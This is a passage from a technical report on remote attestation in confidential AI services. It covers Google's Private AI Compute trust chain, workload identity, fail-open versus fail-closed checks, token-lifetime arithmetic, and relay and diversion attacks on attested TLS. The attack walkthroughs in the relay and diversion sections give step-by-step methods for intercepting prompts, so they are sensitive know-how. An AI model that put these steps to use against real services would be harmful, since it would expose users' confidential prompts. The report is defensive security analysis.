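- The approved front-end software really does check the next server, and refuses any peer that isn't the one it expects.
- The orchestration server does the same for the model server and the filters. The filters see the answer, which may reveal as much as the prompt.
- The TPU platform keeps administrators out of the model server, where the prompt is unencrypted.
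- Borg Prime signs tokens only for genuine hardware and approved images, and its list of images contains none that leaks data.
- Keystore obeys only valid tokens, and the servers have the right root key and the right time.

If one assumption fails, correct behaviour at the other hops won't protect the prompt. An altered orchestration server that obtained a token would receive everything the front end sent it, even if the front end had passed its own attestation.

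The word "expects" in the first assumption matters because a valid token proves only that Borg Prime approved some program, and Google could run many attested programs for different purposes. If the front end accepted any valid token, it could send real prompts to a test service that logs its input. The front end must therefore also check which service and image the token names. Google's 2017 paper gives a similar example, in which production services refuse connections from development versions of the same services, even though those versions have genuine certificates.

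Borg Prime is the most critical component because every server accepts its signature. An attacker who could make it sign a token for a key they chose could pose as any server in the chain. Borg Prime and Keystore are separate systems, each with procedures that prevent a single insider from compromising it, but Keystore would not stop this attack because it relies on the same tokens.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that data can leak only if Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware allows it. They consider this centralisation acceptable because Google as a whole could always access the data. The conclusion assumes that the approved software has no exploitable flaw, which is a strong assumption for a large system. The argument about centralisation is convincing for a user who worries about Google itself, but less so for one who worries about an intruder, because an intruder who took over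 Borg Prime would gain power that no single server in the chain has. Requiring a signature from a second verifier, run by different people, would reduce that risk.

### Workload identities with SPIFFE and SPIRE

Other companies can set up a similar system with open-source software. SPIFFE is a standard for giving services names and certificates, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server, which signs the certificates, and an agent on every machine, which hands them out:

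1. An administrator registers each service with the central server, giving its name and the properties that identify it, such as its user account on the machine or its service account in Kubernetes.
2. When an agent starts, it proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it presents an identity document that Amazon issued to the machine, and the central server asks Amazon whether the document is valid. The agent then receives a certificate of its own.
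3. The agent downloads the registrations that apply to this machine, and the central server signs a certificate for each.
4. When a service asks for its certificate, the agent gets the service's process ID from the operating system's kernel, looks up the properties of that process, compares them with the registrations and returns the matching certificate.

Two services can then use their certificates for mutual TLS. In RFC 9334's terms, the second step resembles a background check with Amazon as the verifier, and the certificate works like a passport. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* from CNCF TAG Security, part of the foundation that hosts the project, likewise describes verifying both the machine and how the service was deployed on it.

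SPIRE's documentation calls both levels attestation, but by default neither measures software. The machine's proof can be a cloud provider's document, a key in a TPM or a single-use token, and the service's proof is a description of how the process started. If an administrator launched the altered orchestration server under the usual account, it would receive the usual certificate. The operating system could also give the agent false information about which process is requesting a certificate. Because the agent creates the private keys for the services on its machine, someone who controls the agent can impersonate all of them.

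SPIRE accepts custom plug-ins for checking machines, so a company could write one that verifies an AMD or Intel attestation report. The certificates would then depend on the machine's measured image. To get close to Google's arrangement, that image would have to include the kernel and the agent, and the agent would have to identify a service by a hash of its program instead of by its account. A company that changed only the machine check would know that the agent was genuine but not which program had received the certificate.

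### Attesting the program that calls the enclave

Some TEEs protect only the part of a program that runs inside an enclave. The rest, which Sasaki and colleagues call the client application, runs outside the enclave on the same machine and calls functions inside it. The enclave's attestation doesn't cover the client application, so a malicious program can load a genuine enclave and pass it altered inputs or call its functions in the wrong order, and the enclave will still pass attestation.

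Their protocol, PRA-TLS, adds evidence about the calling program to the enclave's own. A small background program, the attester daemon, runs on the machine, and only it may use the TPM to sign evidence. A remote verifier has in advance the correct measurement of the enclave, the expected boot measurements of the machine and a hash of the genuine calling program. A connection then proceeds as follows:

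1. The enclave opens a TLS connection to the verifier and receives a nonce.
2. The enclave sends the nonce to the daemon through the calling program.
3. The daemon hashes the calling program's code and combines the hash with the nonce. The TPM signs this value together with the machine's boot measurements.
4. The daemon also encrypts the nonce with a key that only enclaves from the same developer on the same machine can derive.
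5. The enclave encrypts the nonce with its own copy of that key and compares the results. If they match, the daemon is on the same machine.
6. The enclave puts the evidence into its TLS certificate, next to the usual evidence about itself, and the verifier checks both.

Without steps 4 and 5, a malicious calling program could forward the nonce to an honest machine with an identical configuration and return that machine's evidence as its own.

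Sasaki and colleagues checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol. It found no way to replay old evidence, forge evidence or relay it from another machine. The model assumes that the TLS connection is secure and that the daemon and the kernel are intact. It omits the enclave's attestation, for which Sasaki and colleagues rely on earlier analyses. SGX normally protects an enclave even from a hostile kernel, but a verifier that uses PRA-TLS to check the calling program has to include the kernel in its trusted computing base.

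AI services that use confidential virtual machines mostly avoid this problem, because the calling program runs inside the protected area and the same evidence can cover it. The 1.3-second handshake would also add a long delay to every prompt if a service opened a new connection each time. The delay would matter much less between two servers that connect once and keep the connection open, but the calling program would then be checked only when they connect.

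## What happens when a check fails

A check can end in a pass, a refusal or no answer, for instance because the verifier is down or the evidence never arrived. A system **fails closed** if it stops unless the check passes. It **fails open** if it continues when a check fails or cannot be completed. Few designers would let a connection proceed after a refusal caused by, for example, an unknown measurement. Deciding what to do without an answer is harder, because refusing then also blocks unaltered servers.

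### Where a server gets stopped

Private AI Compute has five points at which it can stop an altered server from reading prompts:

1. **Scheduling.** Google starts the service's programs only on machines that run the intended software, and Borg's binary authorization refuses a program whose code nobody reviewed.
2. **Credential.** If an administrator starts the program anyway, its attestation doesn't match Google's reference values, and it gets no workload credential.
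3. **Key.** A front end without a credential also can't use the service's long-lived private key, because Keystore acts only for a server with a valid token.
4. **Handshake.** Any server that connects to the altered one asks for its credential, finds none and closes the connection.
5. **Client.** The phone never encrypts a prompt for a front end that can't show control of the expected key.

Microsoft's Azure cloud blocks a confidential virtual machine even earlier, during boot, if it fails attestation. According to Microsoft, Azure releases the keys to the machine's disk and virtual TPM only after the machine passes attestation, which it must do at every boot, so a machine that fails never finishes starting.

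Withholding a credential or key is more reliable than checking a result and then deciding what to do. If a programmer forgets to handle a refused key request, the server still has no key and can't decrypt anything. A handshake or client check depends on code to read the result and stop, so a bug there can let data through. The client's check is still the only one of the five that runs on the user's own device. Apple's devices also refuse locally.

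Repairing the refused server may then require wider access than Google allows while the service is running. Anderson and colleagues reviewed two sets of administrator rules, a looser one for setting up a machine and a strict one for serving requests. Google says that going back to the looser rules requires a fresh installation, so an administrator can't use them to reach data. The reviewers found the strict rules appropriate but didn't examine how Google implements them.

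### Causes of failure and what the caller sees

Verifiers report the causes of failure in some detail. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* separates a corrupted report from a failed lookup, in which the verifier finds no published manifest for the GPU's driver or firmware version. NVIDIA also has error codes for a missing GPU and for a report that took too long to arrive. According to Microsoft, Azure's attestation service gives one message when a machine's firmware is below Azure's minimum and another when the firmware data in the evidence is invalid.

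| Cause | Where it is caught | What the caller sees | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad signature or damaged report | Verifier | An error code for an invalid report | Only if the network damaged it |
| Stale nonce | Verifier | A refusal | Yes, with a new nonce |
| Unknown measurement | Verifier | The server gets no credential, and its peers close the connection | No |
| No manifest for a GPU's driver or firmware | Verifier | A failed lookup | Not until the operator installs a listed version |
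| Outdated firmware | Verifier | An error naming the minimum | Not until the operator patches the machine |
| Expired token | The other server in the handshake, or the key service | An aborted handshake or a refused key request | Yes, after renewal |
| Missing evidence | Verifier or relying party | An error such as "no GPU found" | Sometimes, if a driver was still loading |
| Unreachable verifier | Whoever called it | A timeout | Yes, once the verifier is back |

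An application that sends prompts usually gets much less information about a failure. Prem's client software raises the same type of error when the attestation exchange fails and when Prem's gateway rejects the request before attestation finishes, perhaps because the customer's API key is wrong. In the first case, the only useful details are in the client's log. Prem supplies a function to tell the two cases apart and advises developers to call it first. A developer who doesn't may mistake an expired API key for an attestation failure and turn attestation off.

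Prem also recommends recording each decision with its time, the model requested, the policy version, the results of the nonce and measurement checks, and the reason. The record should never contain prompts, answers or keys.

Block's admission controller caches only permanent failures, so it has to decide which failures are permanent. It treats any error it doesn't recognise as temporary, and it blocks the image whether the failure is temporary or permanent. The cache can delay legitimate deployments, because a team that forgets to sign an image and signs it a minute later may still have to wait up to an hour.

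### A check that succeeds with nothing to check

A program can also fail open by accident. Anderson and colleagues found an example in the Oak library, which handles the session between the phone and Google's front end. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, a function called verify_session_binding confirms that each attested key belongs to this particular session. It receives a list of attestation results and a list of bindings, which are the values that tie an attested key to the handshake. The function works as follows:

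1. Take the next attestation result.
2. If the result is a success, find the matching binding and verify it against the hash of the handshake. If the binding is missing or wrong, stop and return an error.
3. If the result is not a success, do nothing.
4. When no results are left, return success.

| Attestation results | What the function does | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| One success with a valid binding | Verifies the binding | Success |
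| One success with a missing or wrong binding | Stops | Error |
| Only failures | Skips each one | Success |
| None | Nothing | Success |

The last two rows are the dangerous cases. The function tests whether every successful attestation has a valid binding, which is trivially true if none succeeded, so it should also require at least one success. The Noise handshake that Google uses here doesn't identify either side by itself, so a session accepted without a binding would be encrypted but could connect to an unknown machine.

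Anderson and colleagues write that the missing success "should not happen in normal circumstances", because other code should already have ended a session whose attestation failed. They call the function "a bit fragile" and list it among observations that didn't amount to security findings. But they warn that a bug elsewhere could help an attacker to reach this state, and advise Google to return a failure if the function has verified no bindings. This is sound advice, because the fix needs little more than a counter and would make the function safe without relying on every caller. Google told the reviewers that it had filed bugs for some of their observations, but the review doesn't list which ones.

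The reviewers saw a wider pattern in the library, where several functions assume valid input and don't fail safely by default. In one case the library fails closed, but too abruptly, crashing the whole program if an application selects a handshake variant that the library doesn't implement. The crash leaks no data, but an attacker who could influence that setting could take the service down, so the reviewers suggested returning an error instead.

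The same mistake is easy to make with other software. As described earlier, Intel's library returns a general success code for a well-formed quote and returns the verdict separately. Prem's verifier has a low-level function that fetches evidence without verifying it, and Prem warns that a successful fetch does not mean the evidence passed. A command-line tool that Google provided for auditors accepted malformed input and exited with the success code, so a script relying on that code would have missed the problem. Google says it has fixed the tool.

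### What clients do by default

Prem's client checks the server before each request unless it has a recent result. It sends a challenge, verifies the evidence on the customer's side, reads a session ID from the reply, and then sends the encrypted prompt with that ID. If the network fails, it tries up to four times in total. If anything else fails or the session ID is missing, the client raises an error before sending the prompt.

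Prem's client reuses a successful result for 30 seconds for the same API key and model, so a server that loses its approval just after a check could keep receiving prompts for the rest of that time. The client and the proxy each have an option to turn attestation off. An application works just as well with attestation off, so a setting left over from testing could go unnoticed in production. The operator should look for both settings before each release.

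Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has customers run a small proxy that checks the company's protected servers. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two routes, and on either one the proxy refuses the connection if the policy doesn't match. For AMD machines, the proxy sends a new nonce each time it fetches the server's encryption key. It appraises the evidence itself, except that an NVIDIA service compares the GPU's measurements. For Intel machines, Intel's attestation service appraises the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes.

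Each reply from the model also comes with an attestation certificate that the customer's application can check to help decide whether to trust the answer. The application has already sent the prompt by then, so protecting it depends on the proxy's earlier check.

Cohere publishes its policies on GitHub, and the proxy installs a new one only after verifying its signature. Cohere therefore calls GitHub an availability dependency rather than a trust dependency. This is mostly right, since someone who controls the download can't plant a false policy. But if the proxy keeps its last policy while GitHub is unreachable, blocking the download could keep a flawed version approved for longer.

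### When Kubernetes cannot reach the check

Kubernetes gets decisions from its admission controllers through webhooks, which are calls to a separate web service. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two settings for a call that fails or times out. "Fail", the default, rejects the request, and "Ignore" lets it through. Calls time out after 10 seconds by default, and operators can set this limit anywhere from 1 to 30 seconds.

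Products that use Kubernetes admission control often fail open, meaning they allow a deployment when the check can't run. According to Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed*, version 3.17 of this open-source admission controller sets `failurePolicy` to `Ignore` and relies on a later audit to find violations it let through. Google Cloud's commercial Binary Authorization also fails open on GKE, Google's managed version of Kubernetes. If the service is unavailable or times out, GKE deploys the image, treats the result as unknown and writes a log entry, according to Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE*. Kubernetes' older ImagePolicyWebhook has a separate setting, `defaultAllow`, which GoLinuxCloud's *Allow Trusted Images with ImagePolicyWebhook* warns readers not to confuse with `failurePolicy`.

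| System | If no answer comes | How long it reuses a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Prem's client | Stops, after up to four attempts | 30 seconds |
| Cohere's proxy | Refuses the connection | Until the next key fetch on AMD, a few minutes on Intel |
| Kubernetes webhook, default setting | Rejects the request | Not at all |
| Block's controller | Rejects the image, except in system namespaces | 1 hour |
| Gatekeeper 3.17 | Admits the request and audits it later | Not at all |
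| Google Cloud's Binary Authorization on GKE | Deploys the image and logs it | Not documented with the logs |

The clients all fail closed, but only some of the admission checks do. A client that refuses loses one request, but an admission controller that refuses can stop a whole cluster from working, including the components needed to repair the controller.

*How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* (Egan) describes an outage at a customer of Jetstack, a Kubernetes consultancy. The team was upgrading a GKE cluster that many developers used for testing. The second of the cluster's control servers had to update a system setting, which required approval from an admission webhook whose server had stopped responding. The update timed out, so the control server failed its health check and kept restarting. With the control plane only partly available, the worker machines couldn't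 report that they were healthy. GKE's automatic repair then repeatedly destroyed and recreated them, and every team lost service.

The webhook only had to check two kinds of network resource, neither of which was involved. The team deleted it to end the outage, then brought it back with a narrower scope and an automatic restart. Egan doesn't report whether its failure policy was Fail or Ignore. Ignore wouldn't necessarily have prevented the outage, because Kubernetes still waits for the timeout on every request before it proceeds without the webhook.

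If a check fails open, an attacker can overload it until it times out, and an unapproved image will then be running before anyone reads the audit log. For an AI service, attestation limits the damage as long as the image can't get the credential it needs to receive prompts. A company that has only the admission check should fail closed for the programs that handle prompts and exempt the few system components that the cluster needs to recover. Block follows this pattern and raises an alert when errors are frequent enough for its system namespaces to fail open. Kubernetes counts rejections caused by a broken webhook separately from real refusals, so operators can tell them apart.

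### Token lifetimes and outages

Servers that already hold workload credentials can survive a short verifier outage. Anderson and colleagues describe Borg Prime's tokens only as time-limited, but if they last 60 minutes and each server renews its token after 30, a server whose renewal fails still has 30 minutes before its token expires.

At any moment, the tokens are between 0 and 30 minutes old, spread evenly, and have between 30 and 60 minutes left. If the verifier fails now, nothing happens for half an hour. After 40 minutes, every server whose token had less than 40 minutes left is without one. That is the range from 30 to 40 out of a range from 30 to 60, or a third of the servers. After 60 minutes no server has a valid token. In general, if L is the lifetime, R the renewal interval and D the length of the outage, the share of servers without a credential at the end is

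(D − (L − R)) / R

for outages between L − R and L.

A longer lifetime would cover longer outages, but it also helps an attacker. Suppose the operator withdraws a server's approval. If that server renewed its token a moment earlier, it can use the token for another 60 minutes, and the average is 45. The two quantities to weigh are the outage that every server survives, L − R, and the longest time a rejected server keeps a valid token, L:

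| Lifetime | Renewed every | Outage all servers survive | Longest use after rejection | Renewals per server per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 288 |
| 60 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 48 |
| 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 50 minutes | 60 minutes | 144 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2 |

Renewing earlier is the easiest improvement. It lets the service survive a 50-minute outage instead of a 30-minute one without lengthening the worst case after a rejection, but it triples the verifier's work.

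The formula leaves out two effects that make real outages worse. First, a server that restarts during the outage generates a new key and can't get a token for it, so the operator should stop all software releases until the verifier is back. Second, when the verifier returns, every server that missed a renewal requests a token at once. Their later renewals stay bunched together, so in the next outage their tokens could all expire within a few minutes of each other. Adding a random delay to each renewal spreads them out again.

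Servers can also check a revocation list, perhaps once a minute, which would cut the exposure after a rejection from an hour to about a minute. The operator then has to decide what a server does when it can't fetch the list, which is the original problem again. A sensible compromise is for servers to accept an old list for a short, fixed time and refuse after that.

Phala, the hosting company, had an outage much longer than these margins. Its *2025-08-29 prod6 attestation generation failure* (2025) describes 201 minutes in which confidential virtual machines on one host could not produce attestation evidence and new ones could not start. The Intel service that signs quotes on that host had failed after a network problem. Phala was not monitoring the service and learned of the failure from a customer 71 minutes later. With 60-minute tokens, every server on the host would have lost its credential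 by then. Restarting the service fixed the problem.

Spreading each service over several hosts would have helped Phala, but a backup verifier would not have, because signing has to happen on the same physical machine as the virtual machine. A single token lifetime would have had to be nearly seven hours to cover the whole 201 minutes with renewal at the halfway point, and a rejected server could have used its token for just as long.

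Some checks also depend on outside services. In the design that Cohere uses for AMD machines, a customer can't finish checking a GPU while NVIDIA's attestation service is down. NVIDIA (2025) lists that service, its manifest service and its revocation service on a public status page. The page records a problem with NVIDIA's wider cloud platform that lasted 2 hours and 40 minutes on 10 June 2025, but doesn't show whether it affected attestation.

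An attacker can also cause an outage. Anderson and colleagues found that a client could exhaust a server's memory by sending excess attestation data before the Noise handshake began, and Google told them it was working on a fix. A service that fails closed stops responding during such an attack but does not expose its data.

### Releasing new software

During a release, while the verifier accepts both the old and the new version, the order of the steps matters:

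1. Build the new version and compute its measurement.
2. Publish the measurement and add it to every verifier's list. Google publishes the hashes of its Private AI Compute programs before they serve any traffic.
3. Start servers with the new version and wait until they have credentials.
4. Move requests to them and shut down the old servers.
5. Remove the old measurement from the lists.

If the operator starts the new servers before step 2 is complete, those servers get no credentials. This does no harm while the old servers keep running. But a release system that replaces servers without waiting for the new ones to pass attestation can shut down every working server.

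If customers verify the evidence themselves, their computers also hold a copy of the list. Prem's client and Cohere's proxy both fetch signed reference values from the provider. A customer whose copy is out of date will refuse a genuine new server, and nothing will look wrong on the provider's side. Google's phones avoid this problem because they hold only a public key, but they can't distinguish one release from another.

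Operators tend to postpone step 5, removing the old measurement, so that they can roll back if the new version has problems. Removal also doesn't take effect at once. Servers running the old version keep their tokens until expiry, so with 60-minute tokens the operator has to wait an hour, or shut those servers down, before treating the old version as gone.

### Firmware updates and old data

Firmware is harder to coordinate because the manufacturer decides when a version becomes unacceptable. After a vulnerability becomes public, Intel runs a procedure called TCB Recovery, which lets verifiers see whether a machine has the fix.

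The operator should patch all the machines before the verifier raises its minimum version. If a service has 300 hosts and restarts 10 at a time, with each group taking 30 minutes, patching them all takes 15 hours. A verifier that raised the minimum after the first group would reject the other 290 hosts, while one that waited would accept vulnerable hosts until patching finished. Intel's verification library lets each relying party set its own grace period, so a service that handles medical prompts could set a shorter one than a service that translates menus. The library can also accept expired firmware data, for a grace period longer than the data's own validity. This setting is a limited form of failing open, and it should have an end date.

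A check can fail because the data about a machine is old, even when the machine is fine. *Azure THIM has expired* (Curtis, 2025), a May 2025 post on a Microsoft support forum, reports that a company's services could not start because its verifier rejected an expired certificate. Intel had warned that verifiers using old firmware data would begin to fail, and Azure's cache was still serving data from 2023. This is one customer's account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it shows that a cache built to protect customers from an Intel outage can also cause an outage.

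Old revocation lists cause the opposite error, in which a verifier accepts a machine it should reject. After the TEE.fail attack produced fake evidence with a genuine Intel key, Intel updated its revocation lists. But the TEE.fail researchers' sample verification tool included a copy of the old list, and Intel warned that the tool would still accept the fakes.

Verifiers also change or close. Intel shut down an older attestation service for its SGX enclaves, including every active version of its interface, on 2 April 2025, and had told customers to move before then. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require an API key from 15 August 2025. A relying party that missed such a notice would see sudden refusals, as in an outage. If its software failed open, it would instead have no protection and not notice.

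### Long connections

The token arithmetic holds only if every open connection has an unexpired token. The simplest way to ensure this is to close each connection when its token expires. With 60-minute tokens renewed halfway, each connection would last between 30 and 60 minutes, and the servers would then repeat the handshake with the newest token. Alternatively, each side can send its renewed token over the open connection, and the other side stops sending prompts if the token doesn't arrive in time. This avoids new handshakes, but the renewed token must cover the same key as the old one, or it isn't evidence about the machine at the other end.

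Google's front end refreshes the key it uses to tie attestation to a session, and Anderson and colleagues judged the refresh design to be sound. The problem hardly arises on the phone's side, because sessions are short and each new prompt requires new authentication.

Some systems re-attest a running machine only to raise an alarm. Azure's attestation service periodically checks the boot measurements of Trusted Launch machines, which are ordinary virtual machines with secure boot and a virtual TPM. Microsoft describes a failure as a sign of possible malware, and customers see it as an alert in Microsoft's security product while the machine keeps running. This is reasonable for a company monitoring its own servers, because a false alarm leads to an investigation instead of an outage. If a server handles other people's prompts, a failed check should also stop new prompts from reaching it.

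The best time for a relying party to check a token, and apply any new refusal, is just before it sends each prompt, while it can still protect that prompt. A large model can take minutes to generate an answer, and the token may expire during that time. Cutting the connection then would deny the user the rest of the answer without protecting the prompt, which the server has already read.

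## Relay and diversion attacks on attested connections

A client can run every check correctly, have them all pass, and still send its prompt to the wrong machine, because the attestation evidence can come from one machine while the connection ends at another.

Channel binding is supposed to close this gap, usually by putting the server's public key, or a hash of it, in the evidence. Two attacks can get past it. In a **diversion** attack, the client connects to a different machine from the one it intended, but one with the same measurements. In a **relay** attack, the client accepts evidence from one machine while its data goes to another. News coverage has tended to confuse the two. For example, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports a diversion attack but gives the test results for relay attacks.

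### Diversion

Suppose a clinic sends patient notes to a model server in Frankfurt, and its software accepts any genuine AMD machine with the right launch measurement.

1. The clinic's software connects to the Frankfurt server.
2. An attacker who controls part of the network sends the connection to a second machine. It is also a genuine AMD machine running the approved image, but the attacker owns it.
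3. The second machine generates a key pair and puts a hash of the public key in its evidence, as the approved software always does.
4. The clinic's software checks the certificate chain, the measurement, the nonce and the key, and all of them are correct.
5. The notes go to the attacker's machine.

The attacker can't simply print the notes, because the software is approved. But the machine is in the attacker's building, where physical attacks on the chip become possible, and the attacker can choose the oldest firmware that the clinic's policy still allows. Diversion is therefore most dangerous when combined with another weakness.

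The attacker must control the client's traffic and have a machine that the client's policy accepts. If the image is public, the attacker can easily get such a machine by running the image on a confidential virtual machine rented from a cloud company. A stricter measurement policy wouldn't exclude this machine.

The client needs something that identifies the machine or its operator. An ordinary certificate for the service's domain name works as long as only the real service has the private key. A list of the operator's chip identifiers would also work, but the client must get the list from a source it trusts. A third option is a signed approval from the provider, like the tokens that Borg Prime issues to Google's servers.

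### Relay

To carry out a relay attack, the attacker needs control of the client's traffic and a copy of the private key that matches the public key in the evidence. The attacker's own machine doesn't have to be a protected one.

1. The client starts a TLS handshake, sending its half of an ephemeral key exchange and a nonce. The attacker intercepts both.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the genuine server, passes on the nonce and receives fresh evidence that covers the nonce and the server's public key.
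3. The attacker replies to the client with a key-exchange value of their own, the server's certificate and the genuine evidence.
4. The attacker signs the record of this handshake with the stolen private key.
5. The client finds fresh evidence, an approved measurement, a certificate key that matches the evidence and a valid signature, so it accepts.
6. The client encrypts its prompt with a key that the attacker also knows. The attacker reads the prompt, forwards it to the genuine server and returns the genuine answer.

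An attacker who can steal a key from protected memory can sometimes steal the prompts too. But a flaw that leaks a few bytes once may be enough to get the key, and the attacker can then use it from another computer without accessing the server again. The key may also have existed outside the protected machine, for instance if an operator generated it elsewhere and delivered it at start-up.

A key that nobody has stolen can still be easy to guess, and evidence that covers the key doesn't rule this out. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, in which some forms of a random-number instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They say the flaw doesn't prove that any particular attested service had weak keys. A virtual machine restored from an old copy could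 also repeat random numbers it has already used.

*Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link* (Kolga and Albers, 2026) recommends protecting the key with a small trusted component that runs below the guest's operating system. Google's internal tokens also depend on a private key.

### Before, during or after the handshake

Attested TLS designs, which combine attestation with TLS, differ in when the hardware signs the evidence. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* (Sardar, 2026) compares the three possibilities. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led most of the published work on relay and diversion attacks.

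| Evidence signed | What has to change | Attacks found by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handshake | How the service gets its certificates, and the application | Replay and diversion |
| During the handshake | The TLS protocol itself, and the application | Diversion and relay |
| After the handshake | Only the application | None known |

Intel's RA-TLS is the best-known example of the first kind. The server puts its evidence in its TLS certificate, so one piece of evidence can serve many connections. This saves time but lets an attacker replay old evidence. In the simplest version, the server signs its own certificate, so no outside authority confirms whose server it is.

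Signing evidence during the handshake (intra-handshake or early attestation) lets the client send a nonce and receive fresh evidence before it sends any data. Signing it afterwards usually takes another exchange of messages, and the application has to hold back its data until the evidence passes verification.

### Seven ways to bind the evidence

Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet tested early attestation with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. Their model covers full TLS 1.3 handshakes in which only the server authenticates itself. They started from a version that already prevented diversion attacks, to see whether relay attacks would still work.

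The security property they tested is simple. Let *ev* be a piece of evidence, *x* the secret of the session in which the client accepts it, and *y* the secret of the session in which the server issued it. Then for every *ev*, *x* and *y*,

client accepts (ev, x) and server issues (ev, y) ⟹ x = y

They tried seven choices of what the server should put in its evidence:

| | Value in the evidence | Where designers used it |
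|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | An earlier version of Meta's system |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a test implementation of the Confidential Computing Consortium, Meta's updated specification |
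| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An early proposal for a TLS extension |

ProVerif found relay attacks on all seven methods. The attacks don't depend on a weak hash function or key exchange. The first method is the weakest, because in Sardar's trace the attacker only passes on the nonce and doesn't need a stolen key.

None of the seven values depends on the secret that the client and server share. A toy key exchange using powers of 5 modulo 23 shows why this matters. The client picks 6 and sends 5⁶ = 8. The genuine server picks 15 and sends 5¹⁵ = 19, but the attacker intercepts the 19. The attacker picks 13 and sends the client 5¹³ = 21, then picks 3 and sends the server 5³ = 10.

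The client's shared secret is now 21⁶ = 18, and the attacker computes the same number as 8¹³. On the other connection, the server and the attacker share 10¹⁵ = 19³ = 5. A hash of the nonce and the server's public key is the same on both connections, so the client doesn't detect the attack. If the server also included the session's secret in the hash, it would use 5 while the client expected 18, and the client would refuse the connection. The attacker could make the secrets match by passing on 8 and 19 unchanged, which gives both ends the secret 2. But with numbers of realistic size, the attacker couldn't compute that secret and so couldn't read the prompt.

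Real protocols use a value derived from the secret, and the timing of the evidence limits which one. TLS 1.3 offers three levels:

1. **The shared secret itself**, which depends only on the two key-exchange values.
2. **The client's handshake key**, which also depends on the first message from each side. It protects the client's last handshake message.
3. **The client's application key**, which depends on everything up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. It protects the prompt.

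Both sides compute the application key from a record of the handshake, which includes any evidence the server sends during it. The server can't tie that evidence to the application key, because it would need the key before it could create the evidence. Early attestation can therefore reach the second level at most. Sardar argues that this isn't enough, because the server hasn't yet authenticated itself when the handshake key is first used.

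Sardar and his co-authors recommend attestation after the TLS handshake. Both sides can then use a standard TLS function, the exporter, to derive a value from the finished session, and the server can include that value in the evidence. In a message to the IETF TLS mailing list, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, Sardar wrote that evidence without this link to the session remains open to relay attacks. The recommended protocol has no known attack, but its security has not yet been proven. The abstract of Sardar's talk *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes the protocol's formal analysis as still in progress.

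### What reviewers checked and what they didn't

Two peer-reviewed papers support these results. Sardar, Mariam Moustafa and Tuomas Aura found the diversion attacks in Intel's RA-TLS and in a proposed TLS extension for attestation, and presented them at the AsiaCCS conference in 2026. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet's paper on relays was accepted at ESORICS 2026, a European security conference.

The third document is an Internet-Draft. Anyone can submit one to the IETF, and it expires after six months. Sardar posted the first version, *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697 of CVSS 7.5)* (2026), alone on 6 July 2026. By September it had reached revision 28, with ten authors and a new title, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*. The IETF has not endorsed it. The status page for an August revision, Sardar's *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), lists no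 publication stream and no responsible area director. The September draft is still the fullest public record of what happened after the discovery:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The researchers report the relay flaw to the vendor |
| 14 December 2025 | The vendor acknowledges it |
| 11 January 2026 | They inform the IETF |
| 27 February 2026 | The vendor announces the flaw publicly |
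| 23 March 2026 | Cocos AI publishes an advisory with a severity of 7.8 out of 10 |
| 26 March 2026 | The flaw enters the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 |
| 22 July 2026 | The Confidential Computing Consortium's implementation is archived |
| 23 July 2026 | The authors of the proposed TLS extension withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory for Contrast, with a severity of 7.4 |
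| 3–4 September 2026 | Privasys publishes five advisories and moves to attestation after the handshake |

The entry's full title refers to relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys", so the leaked key is part of the official description.

The draft's larger claims need more caution. Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries against early attestation, but the first three describe the same flaw in Cocos AI, and five others cover one problem in five of Privasys's code repositories. Some entries have little to do with when the evidence is signed. In one, Cocos AI's software accepted AMD evidence with an empty guest-supplied field, which is an ordinary missing check. Another, with a severity of at least 9, is titled "Generated policies don't detect all image substitutions", which sounds like a fault in how Contrast writes its policies.

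The paper also compares severity scores and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. This comparison isn't convincing because the table has no score for TEE.fail, the attack that produced fake evidence with a genuine Intel key. The scores therefore can't show which problem is more serious.

### Replies from vendors

Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties can compute together inside confidential virtual machines, accepted the finding. Its *TLS and TEEs* lists the platform as vulnerable, alongside Contrast and Meta's system. Privasys went further and archived its early attestation code in two programming languages. In September, Sardar and colleagues said that Contrast and Meta's system were the remaining implementations of early attestation and that both were still vulnerable.

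Other vendors agree that the flaw is real but object to the conclusion some headlines drew from it. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, writes that the researchers broke one way of combining two protocols, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. He is right about the scope of the research, which assumes the hardware is sound.

Van Lare is an engineering executive at Anjuna, which sells an alternative. In this design, each protected machine must pass attestation to receive a shared secret, which it needs to set up connections with the others. This resembles the release of model weights by a key broker, and it makes sense for connections between servers that belong to one organisation.

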